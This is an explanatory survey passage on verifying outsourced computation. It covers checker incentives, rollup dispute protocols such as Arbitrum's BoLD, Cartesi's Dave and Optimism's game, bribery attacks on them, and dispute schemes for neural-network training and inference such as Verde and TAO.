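Planted errors can also expose checkers who skip their checks. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) studies blockchains in which a committee votes on each new block. Some members are faulty or malicious, some always follow the rules, and the rest maximise their income. Each selfish member chooses the strategy that earns the most in the worst case the faulty or malicious members could cause.

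Under the standard rules, checking honestly is almost never an equilibrium for the selfish members. Fining visible violations makes it an equilibrium that survives small changes in the number of faulty and selfish members. If the protocol also plants errors, honest checking remains an equilibrium for any number of such members up to fixed limits. This is useful because designers rarely know how many participants are selfish.

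The result doesn't apply directly to Truebit, where checkers volunteer and can stay silent without penalty. A buyer would have to appoint checkers, pay them for each job and fine them for approving a planted error. With one planted error per 1,000 jobs, a checker who skips a check saves 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fined, so the fine would have to be at least 100,000. The buyer wouldn't need to fund a jackpot, but each checker would need a very large deposit. Planting an error in one job out of ten would reduce the necessary fine to 1,000.

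Reynouard and colleagues also find that paying part of the fine to the accuser can break up a coalition of selfish members in a single round, but does not reliably do so when the members interact again.

### What Truebit built

Truebit's public code once contained the jackpot scheme. The documentation of its *Incentive layer* lists a jackpot number and a code for forced errors among the data stored with each task. The version Truebit put on Ethereum appears simpler. Truebit's *Glossary* describes one solver per job and any number of checkers, who run the job themselves and split a verification fee equally, but it doesn't mention forced errors or jackpots. Truebit says disputes still go through the verification game.

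Splitting the fee equally rewards checkers who register under several names. A checker with nine rivals earns a tenth of the fee under one name and more than half of it under ten, while running the job only once. Truebit limits this problem by controlling who can register. According to its *FAQ*, participants have to request access and provide information about themselves. But the original design was supposed to work with anonymous strangers.

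Truebit now encourages users to move to Truebit Verify, a newer service that certifies program runs and data requests. Its nodes deposit the company's token, TRU, and earn stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value. When the service opened for public testing, Truebit ran the nodes itself and planned to admit independent operators later. This history offers little evidence about whether jackpots would keep anonymous checkers working.

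On 8 January 2026 an attacker took about 8,535 ether, worth $26.6 million, from Truebit, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). Halborn's *Explained* traces the theft to a pricing error in a five-year-old contract that sold Truebit's token, TRU. The attacker created tokens for almost nothing and sold them back at the normal price. The theft did not involve the verification game, but it shows the danger of taking deposits in a project's own token. After a 99.9% fall in the token's price, a deposit once worth $880 would be worth 88 cents, too little to deter anyone.

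### Proving that a node ran the program

Paying checkers doesn't work if they can claim to have checked without doing so. If they could prove that they had run the program, the buyer could pay them for it directly, without planting errors. Several rollup designs now attempt this, paying nodes to run each batch of transactions whether or not the solver has made a mistake. A node that has run the batch knows the correct result and has already done most of the work of checking, so even a modest reward from the solver's deposit would make a challenge worthwhile.

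Proof of Diligence, which Sheng, Rana and colleagues published in 2024, uses a lottery. A node runs the batch and computes two Merkle roots, one for the new state and one for a record of the run. It feeds both roots and its secret key into a function whose output is unpredictable but can be verified by others. If the output is below a threshold that depends on the node's deposit, the node can claim a reward. If its state root differs from the solver's, it reports the mismatch.

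*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) points out that this lottery proves only that a node knows the roots, which it can get from someone else without running anything. Proof of Diligence treats this as collusion and adds a reward for whistleblowers, which makes independent work the only equilibrium among separate, profit-seeking operators. The reward doesn't address a single operator that runs the batch once and enters the lottery under 50 names, because that operator isn't colluding with anyone.

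TRACE, a design from 2026, requires a node to prove that it knows the record itself, a list of *N* values produced while the program runs. The rollup already stores a commitment to this record. The random challenges used in the proof depend on the node's public key, so a proof made for one identity doesn't work for another. The proof also determines whether the identity wins, so every identity has to do the work before it knows the outcome. A node could still buy the record from another node, but TRACE relies on the cost of transferring so much data to make this unprofitable.

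### How many independent operators a reward can support

A rollup wants many independent operators to run its program, because one operator with 50 identities still has only one machine that can fail or one owner who can take a bribe. Suppose *A* operators share a fixed hourly reward *R* in proportion to their identities. Running a node costs *c* an hour, and each identity costs another *d*. If every operator has one identity, each receives *R*/*A*, and covering their costs requires

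*R* ≥ *A*(*c* + *d*).

An operator that adds a second identity raises its income from *R*/*A* to 2*R*/(*A* + 1) and pays another *d*, but doesn't need a second node. This is unprofitable only if

*R* ≤ *dA*(*A* + 1)/(*A* − 1).

Both conditions can hold only if

*A* ≤ 1 + 2*d*/*c*.

Anchuri and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any reward whose total doesn't fall as more identities join. They estimate that a node on Arbitrum One costs about $1.00 an hour. With a record of 2²⁰ values (about a million), producing proofs for one identity costs $0.91 an hour. The limit is then 2.82, so the reward can support only two independent operators.

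With ten operators, the reward would have to be at least $19.10 an hour to cover their costs. An operator that added a second identity would then receive $3.47 an hour and pay $2.82, gaining 65 cents. Others would do the same until the reward paid for identities instead of machines. With two operators and a reward of $3.82, an operator that added a second identity would lose 27 cents an hour.

Making the proofs more expensive raises the limit. Anchuri and colleagues find that with a record of 2²⁴ values, about 17 million, the reward can support 29 operators. Each identity must then cost at least $14 an hour, which requires a total reward of at least $435 an hour, or $3.8 million a year. Of each $435, $29 pays for running the nodes and the rest pays for the proofs, which have to be expensive to keep operators from registering twice. Proof of Diligence can't raise the limit this way because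 its work per identity is the same whatever the length of the record.

A reward that shrinks when too many identities join can support more operators without expensive proofs. In an example from Anchuri and colleagues, the rollup pays each of *x* identities 63 − 2*x* dollars an hour. Thirty identities receive $3 each, $90 in total, and an operator with one identity makes a profit of $1.09. If one operator adds a second identity, the payment falls to $1 each and that operator loses 82 cents. But the same reward also supports 15 operators with two identities each, who make $3.18 apiece and have no reason to change, so the rollup would pay the same $90 for half as many operators.

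Shrinking rewards are also easy to sabotage, as in the attack that scares off Truebit's checkers. In this example the reward reaches zero at 32 identities, so an attacker with a node and two extra identities could reduce everyone's income to zero for less than $3 an hour.

These calculations assume that operators don't collude, and that an operator with many identities does the full work for every proof. Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to share work that reduces the amount per identity from roughly *N* to *N*^0.936. Ignoring constant factors, this cuts the work by about two-thirds at 2²⁴ values, which would lower the limit from 29 operators to about ten.

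## Keeping disputes short, cheap and hard to block

Suppose the rewards work and an honest challenger checks every answer. It will win any dispute it can play to the end, but it may not be able to play them all. Each dispute takes time, money and computing power, and an attacker can open as many as it can pay for.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of attack that even a correct protocol must withstand. An attacker can prolong disputes so that no result becomes final, or make honest parties spend until they can't afford their next move. It can also keep honest parties' moves off the blockchain for a time, or get its own moves recorded ahead of theirs.

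### Ten false answers

Suppose an attacker posts ten different false answers to the job that costs 100, each from a separate account with a deposit of 880. One honest challenger has to defeat all ten. Each account can make its dispute last a week by waiting as long as the rules allow before every move.

If the rules permit only one dispute at a time, the buyer waits ten weeks and the challenger's deposit stays locked throughout. If all the disputes run at once, the buyer waits one week, but the challenger needs a deposit for each of them:

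| False answers | Wait, one at a time | Challenger's deposit | Wait, all at once | Challenger's deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 880 | 1 week | 880 |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 880 | 1 week | 8,800 |
| 100 | 100 weeks | 880 | 1 week | 88,000 |

The challenger gets its money back at the end, and the attacker loses 880 for each false answer. But a challenger that can't raise 88,000 at the start will lose disputes it could have won, and a false answer may then become final.

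In a rollup, delay also costs everyone who is waiting to withdraw money. In October 2024, when Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion of its users' assets, Arbitrum estimated this cost, assuming that every user wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. Each extra week would have cost them $3.27 million in total, and ten disputes in a row would have cost about $33 million.

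### Arbitrum's original protocol

Arbitrum's developers deployed a version of their 2018 design in 2020. Participants with conflicting claims faced each other in pairs and used bisection to find a disputed step. The loser of each dispute forfeited its deposit and left the contest. Disputes continued until all remaining participants supported the same claim.

Each side had a clock that ran only during its own turn, as in chess. The designers assumed an attacker could block an honest party's moves for up to about a week, so each clock had to allow for that delay plus several hours for the moves themselves. If both sides used all their time, one dispute could last about two weeks.

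In Arbitrum, every honest participant needed its own deposit, even if someone else had already backed the correct claim, because that person might be the attacker's accomplice and lose on purpose. If five honest participants had each disputed ten attacking accounts at once, there would have been 50 disputes. Arbitrum therefore limited each participant to one dispute at a time.

Alvarez and colleagues show how an attacker with ten accounts could exploit this limit. One account backs a false claim and the other nine back the correct one. If the attacker can control the order of transactions, it can make the false account face all nine accomplices before any honest party. Each accomplice plays as slowly as possible and then loses. Including the final dispute against an honest party, the attack takes about 20 windows, or 20 weeks, and costs ten deposits. Adding honest participants wouldn't shorten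 it. For this reason, Arbitrum let only approved parties take part, a little more than ten of them, all with established reputations.

### BoLD

BoLD, which replaced this protocol on 12 February 2025, prevents accomplices from losing on purpose. In the earlier toy program, the correct trace starts at 7, reaches 67 halfway and ends at 27. Under the original protocol, an accomplice could back the correct answer, 27, then give 66 as the halfway state and lose. Under BoLD, everyone who makes a claim must first commit to a Merkle tree of all the states in the trace. Every later move needs a proof that it matches this tree, so nobody can defend the correct tree with a wrong state.

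It therefore doesn't matter who makes the moves. If the party that posted the correct claim goes offline, or was working for the attacker all along, anyone else can continue from the same point. The correct claim needs only one deposit, however many people defend it. A dispute proceeds as follows:

1. A solver posts a claim with a deposit. Anyone who disagrees posts a rival claim with a deposit of its own.
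2. Each claim has a timer, which runs only while no rival contradicts it.
3. A participant splits a contested claim into two halves, and each half becomes a smaller claim with its own timer. The same split answers every rival that disputes that stretch.
4. The participants keep splitting until a contested claim covers a single step, which Ethereum checks.
5. The contract combines the timers of the original claim and its parts. A claim wins when the total reaches one window.

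An attacker that waits before moving only lets the honest side's timers run. Those timers stop only while the honest side's reply is on its way or being blocked, and the protocol relies on these delays totaling at most one window. A dispute therefore ends within two windows, no matter how many false claims there are. Arbitrum's *BoLD* gives the window on Arbitrum One as 6.4 days, so the limit there is about 12.8 days.

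Hashing every state of a long trace is impractical, so BoLD works in levels. With two levels, a trace of 2⁵⁵ steps would need 2³⁰ hashes for a first, coarse comparison and 2²⁵ for the one disputed stretch, instead of 2⁵⁵. Arbitrum uses three levels.

The levels give the attacker a new way to make the honest side spend money, because several false claims at one level can force the honest side to place a deposit for each one at the next level down. Arbitrum therefore requires larger deposits at higher levels. A solver deposits 3,600 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, to post a claim, and disputes at the two lower levels require 555 and 79 ETH. Under Arbitrum's assumptions about transaction fees, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need.

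### Dave

Cartesi, another rollup project, wanted to keep the honest party's costs low, even if disputes took longer. Its first protocol, PRT (2022), also required parties to commit to whole traces, but arranged their claims in a knockout tournament. With eight false claims and one correct one, the honest party plays at most four matches, one per round.

An attacker might block the honest party's moves in any round, so every round needs a long clock. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could delay PRT by five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. PRT also needs levels to avoid hashing every state, and each match can then require its own tournament. With two levels, eight false claims at each level could delay PRT by 4 × 4 = 16 weeks, even if the attacker blocks no moves. Three levels with four false claims at each could take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks.

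Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, set out to remove this multiplication. They let a claim lose several rounds before it drops out, so the rounds can be short:

1. The contract divides the surviving claims into groups of up to four. Within a group, every claim plays every other at the same time.
2. The round lasts 18 hours. A claim that fails to win all its matches receives a mark.
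3. The contract forms new groups from claims with similar numbers of marks, which prevents the attacker from sacrificing some accounts to keep others unmarked.
4. A claim with 21 marks drops out, and the rounds continue until one claim is left.

An attacker has to block the honest party's moves for at least eight hours to make it lose a round. The design assumes that the attacker can block moves for at most a week in total, which is enough to force 21 losses, so a claim that loses more often than that must be false. Dave also avoids levels by making each step much larger. The contract couldn't run such a large step itself, so the winner of a match supplies a cryptographic proof of that one step.

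The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims:

| False claims | Longest dispute, no moves blocked | Longest dispute, a week of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 days | 37 days |
| 4,096 | 30 days | 45 days |
| About a million | 35 days | 50 days |
| About 4 billion | 43 days | 58 days |

The paper's summary gives a range of two to five one-week windows. With the recommended settings, this range holds for up to about a million false claims, but only if nobody blocks any moves.

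Dave's main advantage is its low cost to honest parties. A claim requires a deposit of only 3 ETH. Against a million false claims, the honest party would spend about 7 ETH on transaction fees, while the attacker would lose 3 million ETH. Nehab and colleagues estimate that defending against an attack of that size under BoLD would take 461,539 ETH.

But small deposits also make short delays cheap. One false claim can last 21 rounds, or almost 16 days. That delay would cost an attacker less than $8,000 at the price Arbitrum used in 2024, about $2,560 per ETH. If it held up withdrawals from a rollup as large as Arbitrum One, users could lose more than $7 million in interest. Nehab and colleagues expect few large attacks because the attacker can't win, but they also note that rivals and extortionists might be satisfied with a delay.

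*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) limits the honest party's costs in another way. A solver defending a correct claim faces one challenger in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, and funds each round with the deposits it won in the previous one. It can defeat 200 dishonest challengers in eight rounds, starting with only the money it needs to face one. An honest challenger gets a similar guarantee only if the system limits how many tournaments can run at once.

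### Optimism's dispute game

Optimism, the project behind the rollup OP Mainnet, requires a deposit for the original claim and for every move in the dispute over it. A challenger answers a false result by claiming a different state partway through the trace, and players keep answering each other's claims this way until the dispute reaches a single step. Anyone can make a move for either side, and disputes over many claims can run at the same time.

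The deposits start small and increase by about 9.5% with each move. According to Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)*, the first deposit is worth 400,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and the last about 300 million. At the gas price the design assumes, the deposits rise from 0.08 ETH to 60 ETH. Optimism puts the total for one full line of moves at 631 ETH, or about 316 ETH for each side. Each side has 3.5 days on its clock for the whole line, and a player who inherits a nearly empty clock gets an extension.

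The honest side must answer every false claim that matters, with a new deposit each time. Optimism warns that honest challengers together need more money than the attacker has, or they may run out. Nehab and colleagues set a lower requirement of at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose. If the honest side runs out, Optimism relies on a guardian, a trusted party that can overrule the game and give the attacker's deposits to the honest players. This makes outspending the honest players a poor strategy, but users then depend on the guardian as well as the protocol.

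The player who refutes a false claim receives the whole deposit behind it, so an attacker can recover most of its money by challenging its own claim. Delphi Digital describes this as a way to cause delays at almost no cost.

| Design | Longest dispute | What the honest side needs | What the attacker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's original | About 2 windows per attacking account | A deposit for each honest participant | A deposit for each account |
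| BoLD | 2 windows | About $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends | 3,600 ETH per false claim, plus lower-level deposits |
| Dave | 5 weeks with a million false claims, 7 with blocking | About 10 ETH against a million false claims | 3 ETH per false claim |
| Optimism | Two 3.5-day clocks, plus extensions | Half the attacker's spending or more | A deposit for every false move |

Most comparisons between BoLD and Cartesi's protocols come from the people who designed one or the other. Their calculations largely agree, but Arbitrum's developers give more weight to delay and Cartesi's to the cost of defence.

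### Who can afford to defend

Arbitrum chose a deposit of 3,600 ETH partly to pay for the harm a false claim does. At the 2024 price, the deposit was worth about $9.2 million, almost three times what an extra week's delay would have cost users. Under BoLD, further false claims don't extend the delay beyond its limit, so an attacker gains little by adding them unless it hopes to exhaust the defenders.

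Against a very rich attacker, the ratio of 6.46 may be too low. Defenders would need about $155 million to beat an attacker willing to risk $1 billion, and if they couldn't raise it, the attacker might take everything in the rollup. But a higher ratio would require larger deposits from everyone. With three levels, the top deposit has to grow roughly with the square of the ratio. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion, just to post a claim.

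Arbitrum's answer is to let people pool their money. Anyone can set up a contract that collects deposits for a particular claim, and the contributors don't have to trust one another. If 360 people put in 10 ETH each, they can post a claim together. They need this much only if nobody has posted the correct claim yet. Otherwise they need only the smaller deposits for the lower levels, 634 ETH for one of each. (Another page of Arbitrum's documentation gives 1,110 ETH for a full dispute.)

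Contributors who are right get their money back, so the main drawback is having it locked up for up to two weeks. Those who fund the lower levels also share a reward from Arbitrum of 1% of what the attacker loses. If the attacker loses 3,600 ETH, someone who contributed 10 of the 634 ETH gets about 0.57 ETH. They receive this reward only after a governance vote and an identity check.

A pool also has to fill before the deadline, and its contributors have to know which claim is correct. Anyone who runs a node can check this, but others have to trust someone who does. Nehab and colleagues object that BoLD shuts out people who want to defend a rollup alone. Arbitrum replies that one honest solver is enough. It expects very few solvers on Arbitrum One and proposes that the Arbitrum Foundation run one of them with its own money or the community's.

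### Bribes to keep a move off the record

An honest party with enough money still has to get its moves onto Ethereum. Someone who controlled enough of the money that secures Ethereum could reject every block containing those moves. The major rollups chose challenge windows of about a week because Ethereum's community expects to respond to such an attack within seven days by changing the software to exclude the attacker.

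Berger and colleagues study a cheaper attack. A different operator chooses the contents of each Ethereum block, and the attacker can bribe each one to leave out the honest party's move. In their model, the honest party offers a fee for every block, and the attacker sees the offer before responding. If the attacker offers at least as much, the operator leaves the move out. Whoever wins the block pays what it offered.

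Suppose the window lasts ten blocks, and the honest party needs to make two moves and has 100 to spend. It offers 50 every time. To stop it from making both moves, the attacker has to win nine of the ten blocks, which costs 450. In general, with *T* blocks, *N* necessary moves and an honest budget of *D*, the attacker can guarantee victory only if its budget is at least

*D* × (*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*.

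The honest party can't improve on offering *D*/*N* for every block. If it sometimes offers more, the attacker can let those moves through and save its money for the cheaper blocks.

For BoLD, Berger and colleagues assume a window of 50,000 blocks, about a week, and up to 60 honest moves. Under these assumptions, an attacker has to spend about 832 times as much as the honest party. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could have stolen from Arbitrum, the defenders need $12 million for fees.

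About 2% of Ethereum's operators don't negotiate and fill their blocks with the transactions that pay the most for their size. To keep a move out of such a block, the attacker has to fill almost all of it with its own transactions at the same rate, which costs about 60 times the honest party's offer. This lowers the amount the defenders need to $5.6 million. If about 20 operators could each add transactions to a block, as in a proposal that Ethereum's developers were considering, the attacker would have to bribe them all, and the defenders would need less than $1 million.

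By the same formula, the defenders would need about $84 million if they had to make 60 moves in one day, or 7,200 blocks, so designers can't simply shorten the window. Reducing the number of moves works much better. If the defenders had to make only one move in a week, $200,000 would be enough.

The model leaves out some of the attacker's costs and opportunities. Ethereum's basic transaction charge rises quickly when blocks are full, which makes it expensive to keep filling them. But an attacker could open several BoLD disputes at once. This would require more deposits but might force the honest party to make more than 60 moves. Berger and colleagues leave both for future work.

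### The record in use

Optimism opened its dispute game to everyone on 10 June 2024 and closed it again about two months later. The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reports that outside audits had found several flaws, two of them serious. Nobody had exploited them, but the foundation again restricted the game to approved participants while its developers prepared repairs for September. The developers had not thought the dispute contracts needed an audit, because they could always return to the approved list.

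The security firm Hacken describes a flaw in the clocks of an early version of Optimism's game. An attacker could time its moves so that the honest side had no time left to answer the last one, and the contract would then accept the false result. The developers fixed this by redesigning the clocks.

Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* describes one of the faults found later, an error in how the software loaded transaction data for the last stage of a dispute. The error could have made the wrong side win. This time Optimism kept the game open while it prepared a fix, because its security council could cancel a wrong verdict before anyone withdrew money.

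Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes transactions whose inputs were too large for Ethereum to handle during a dispute. The rollup could process such a transaction, but an honest party couldn't give the referee the data needed to check it. Exploiting the fault would have required about 300 ETH in deposits, which an attacker would lose if the council cancelled the result. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* reports that in January 2026 auditors found three places where a backup proof program could give a different result from the real chain. The developers had fixed all three by the end of March.

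All these later faults affected the match between the program the rollup runs and the one the referee checks. If the two differ, an honest party can make every move correctly and still lose. BoLD has the same weak point, and its governance proposal, *AIP*, gives Arbitrum's Security Council two days at the end of a dispute to intervene if the code that checks the last step has a severe bug. Arbitrum's developers don't endorse open participation for other chains that use BoLD with different settings, because of the risk of spam and attacks.

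Optimism reports that nobody exploited any of these faults. The evidence comes mostly from audits, which reveal more about the code than about whether deposits and rewards would withstand a rich attacker. Arbitrum's public demonstration of a BoLD dispute replays moves from Sepolia, a test network where no real money was at stake.

In May 2026, Base stopped using an interactive game based on Optimism's. A dispute could take dozens of transactions and hundreds of ETH in deposits, and the game needed a contract that emulated an entire computer, which Base found hard to build and maintain. Base also says that a false result could have become final if challengers couldn't fund every dispute, and that it didn't want to rely permanently on a central authority to prevent this.

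In the new system, every claim comes with a proof, usually from trusted hardware, which anyone can overrule with a cryptographic proof. A claim waits five days (originally seven) if it has only one kind of proof and one day if it has both. If two proofs of the same kind contradict each other, the contract disables the system that produced them. Somebody still has to check the claims that rest on hardware alone, but a challenger now needs one transaction instead of dozens. Getting one move through in five days against a $10 billion attacker would cost about $280,000 by Berger and colleagues' formula. The challenger also has to pay for the cryptographic proof, and Base still considers such proofs too expensive to produce for every block.

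Optimism (2026) announced in February that cryptographic proofs would become standard for rollups built with its software, starting with OP Mainnet. L2BEAT still lists OP Mainnet as using interactive disputes.

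## Disputes over neural network training and inference

At the end of a rollup dispute, a contract only has to run one ordinary processor instruction, which it can do exactly. Disputes over neural networks are harder to settle because the networks' states take up many gigabytes and two machines can run the same program correctly yet get slightly different numbers.

A language model with eight billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes if each parameter is a 32-bit number. Adam, a common training method, keeps two more numbers for every parameter, which brings the training state to 96 gigabytes. Each training step changes nearly all of it, so a party can't update its Merkle root by rehashing a few cells, as it can with an ordinary program. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a state of this size. Hashing it after each of 8,000 training steps would take about 33 hours.

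The differences between honest machines come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The 32-bit format has the same problem with larger numbers. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218.

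A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum of thousands of terms among many small processors, and different GPUs split it differently. Their results may differ only in the last bit, but that changes the hash and can get an honest party punished.

### From a training run to a single operation

In Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, the buyer specifies the network, its starting parameters, the training data and the training settings. To deal with the size of the state, Verde searches for the point where two parties diverged in two phases. The first finds the training step, and the second finds the operation within that step.

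In a run of 8,000 steps, each party might save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes and finds the first interval that ends in different states. Both parties rerun those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then rerun the first 20 steps that end in different states, hashing every state. They rerun 420 steps in all, just over 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints, they would rerun 80 steps, or 1%.

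More checkpoints take more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints, but that covers only the parameters. Resuming training with Adam also requires the two extra numbers it keeps for each parameter, which brings the storage to about 1.9 terabytes for 20 checkpoints and 9.6 terabytes for 100.

To rerun the disputed step, the referee would need the 96-gigabyte state and a GPU able to handle it. Verde avoids this by treating the step as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The graph covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how each parameter contributed to the error, and the update of the parameters. For every operation, each party records what the operation was, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over these records serves as the checkpoint hash in the first phase,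 so a party can't change its account of the step later. The referee compares the two lists of records and asks both parties to open the first record that differs.

A toy model with one parameter shows how the referee decides. The parameter is 2, the training example has an input of 3, and the correct output is 5. One training step has four operations:

1. Multiply the parameter by the input to get the prediction: 2 × 3 = 6.
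2. Subtract the correct output to get the error: 6 − 5 = 1.
3. Multiply the error by the input to get the gradient: 1 × 3 = 3.
4. Subtract a tenth of the gradient from the parameter: 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

A lazy solver skips the training and reports that the parameter is still 2. To make its records lead to that result, it gives a gradient of 0 at operation 3. It can explain the 0 in three ways:

| The solver's account of operation 3 | How the referee decides |
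|---|---|
| It was a different operation, which always gives 0 | Looks up operation 3 in the buyer's model |
| It received an error of 0 | Checks the record of operation 2, where both parties agreed on an output of 1 |
| It multiplied 1 by 3 and got 0 | Multiplies 1 by 3 |

If the disputed input is a parameter from the start of the step, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that it belongs to the agreed checkpoint. The referee does arithmetic only when the parties agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The largest operation in most language models can be split further into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

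Even that is awkward for a smart contract, because Ethereum has no built-in support for floating-point numbers. Arun and colleagues leave a contract version for later work. They also leave open how to pay the providers, though they suggest BoLD as a possible template. In the meantime, the buyer's own computer can be the referee.

Some methods require less computation but offer weaker protection. In Proof-of-Learning (2021), the checker reruns only the stretches of training in which the parameters changed most. Arun and colleagues point out that researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on this method. Rerunning steps chosen at random is also weak, since a checker who reruns 1% of 8,000 steps has only a 1% chance of finding a flaw that the solver hid in one of them. A Verde challenger reruns every step and so detects any change that affects the final parameters.

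### Making every machine round the same way

Verde works only if all honest machines produce results that are identical to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps (Reproducible Operators), which makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute entries at the same time and in any order, but it adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, whose results otherwise vary between machines.

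A fixed order leaves some of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard software running the same models in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B, about a billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
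| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B, eight billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

At least two parties have to run each job. If training Llama-1B on an A100 normally costs 100, Verde raises the cost to 167 per party, or 334 for two parties, before any dispute. On the small T4, the total is 948, just under the tenfold limit that Arun and colleagues give for the whole scheme.

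These figures leave out the extra memory and time that 32-bit numbers require. Developers commonly use 16-bit formats instead, but GPUs follow a common standard less consistently in those formats, so RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic. It also works only when each party uses a single GPU. Llama-8B was too large to train in full under these conditions, so the last figure in the table is for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Verde doesn't yet cover the largest training runs, which are the most expensive for buyers to repeat. Those runs use many GPUs, which would also have to combine their results in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues believe the same approach would work there but haven't built it.

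Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another solution in 2024. Each machine calculates in higher precision and rounds the result, which usually removes the differences between machines. The solver also records how it rounded the borderline cases. Training takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. Arun and colleagues object that the extra precision may not always be enough, and that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, or 144 gigabytes over 8,000 steps.

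### Accepting small differences

In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) list two main weaknesses of dispute-based verification for machine learning. Results take a long time to become final, and the method fails when honest machines produce approximate answers. *TAO* addresses the second weakness by tolerating differences that rounding can explain. Each GPU runs its manufacturer's ordinary software, and a challenger disputes a result only if the difference is larger. The required settings slow Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by 0.3%.

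TAO measures differences in two ways. The first uses a worst-case bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. When a machine adds *n* numbers one after another, its error is at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error from one rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,097 numbers, this is 0.024% of that sum. Rounding errors usually partly cancel, so TAO uses a tighter bound of about 4*u*√(*n* − 1), which holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the errors are independent. For 4,097 numbers, this is 0.0015%.

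Real machines differ by much less than the worst-case bounds allow. TAO's measured thresholds came from running each model on 50 sample inputs and four types of GPU, recording the largest differences at each operation, and tripling them. For language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. The model's owner publishes the thresholds along with a commitment to the model, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

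A challenger who finds a difference above the measured thresholds starts a search through the graph of operations. In each round, the solver divides the disputed part into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output is too far off. With two slices per round, the search takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger does 0.4 to 1.2 times the work of running the model once. At the last operation, the solver loses if its output falls outside the worst-case bound. If the output is within that bound but outside the measured thresholds, a committee reruns the operation and votes.

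The committee approach relies on most committee members being honest, an assumption Verde doesn't need. Without an honest majority, an honest challenger can narrow a dispute to the right operation and still lose the vote.

The tolerance also affects how large the fine must be. Suppose a solver can run a smaller model for 20 instead of the agreed one for 100, with a 5% chance of being fined. In TAO's model, the fine must be more than 80/0.05 = 1,600 to deter this. If the thresholds are so tight that 1% of honest solvers also pay the fine, it must be more than 80/(0.05 − 0.01) = 2,000. An honest solver would then lose 20 per job on average to false alarms, which is its whole profit on a fee of 120. In 1,000 honest test runs, TAO raised no false alarms. But a new type of GPU or a software update can produce differences that the thresholds don't allow for, so someone has to repeat the measurements.

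### What an attacker can hide

A solver that secretly uses a smaller or compressed model usually produces numbers far outside the tolerance. A more careful attacker would make many tiny changes, each within the tolerance, that together alter the model's answer.

The TAO paper tests this with an attacker that knows the model, the input and the thresholds. The attacker adjusts the outputs of many operations at once to try to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. Under the measured thresholds, all 1,250 attempts on each of three models failed. Some attempts succeeded when the attacker had to satisfy only the worst-case bounds, which is why TAO needs the committee. The success rate reached 2.4% on Qwen3-8B under the tighter worst-case bounds. Under the looser ones, it reached 12.6% on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model.

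Most of the targets were unlikely answers, so the failed attempts are less reassuring than they look. For each input, the designers sorted the possible answers into five groups by how close they were to being chosen, and picked one at random from each group. Each answer is a token, and Qwen3-8B chooses among roughly 150,000 of them, so even the closest group contained about 30,000. Targets from that group scored on average about 18 points below the chosen token, on a scale where one point makes a token 2.7 times as likely. The attack closed the gap by only 0.8 points, or by about 2 when the thresholds were three times as loose.

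In ordinary text, the runner-up is often much closer than that. A token 0.8 points behind the winner is about 45% as likely to be chosen. If the attack could move the runner-up by as much as it moved the unlikely targets, it could change the next word whenever the top two tokens were close, and one changed word can alter the rest of a reply. TAO acknowledges that small differences can flip a close choice and suggests a tie-break rule fixed in advance. Such a rule needs a threshold for what counts as close, and tokens near that threshold could still fall on either side of it.

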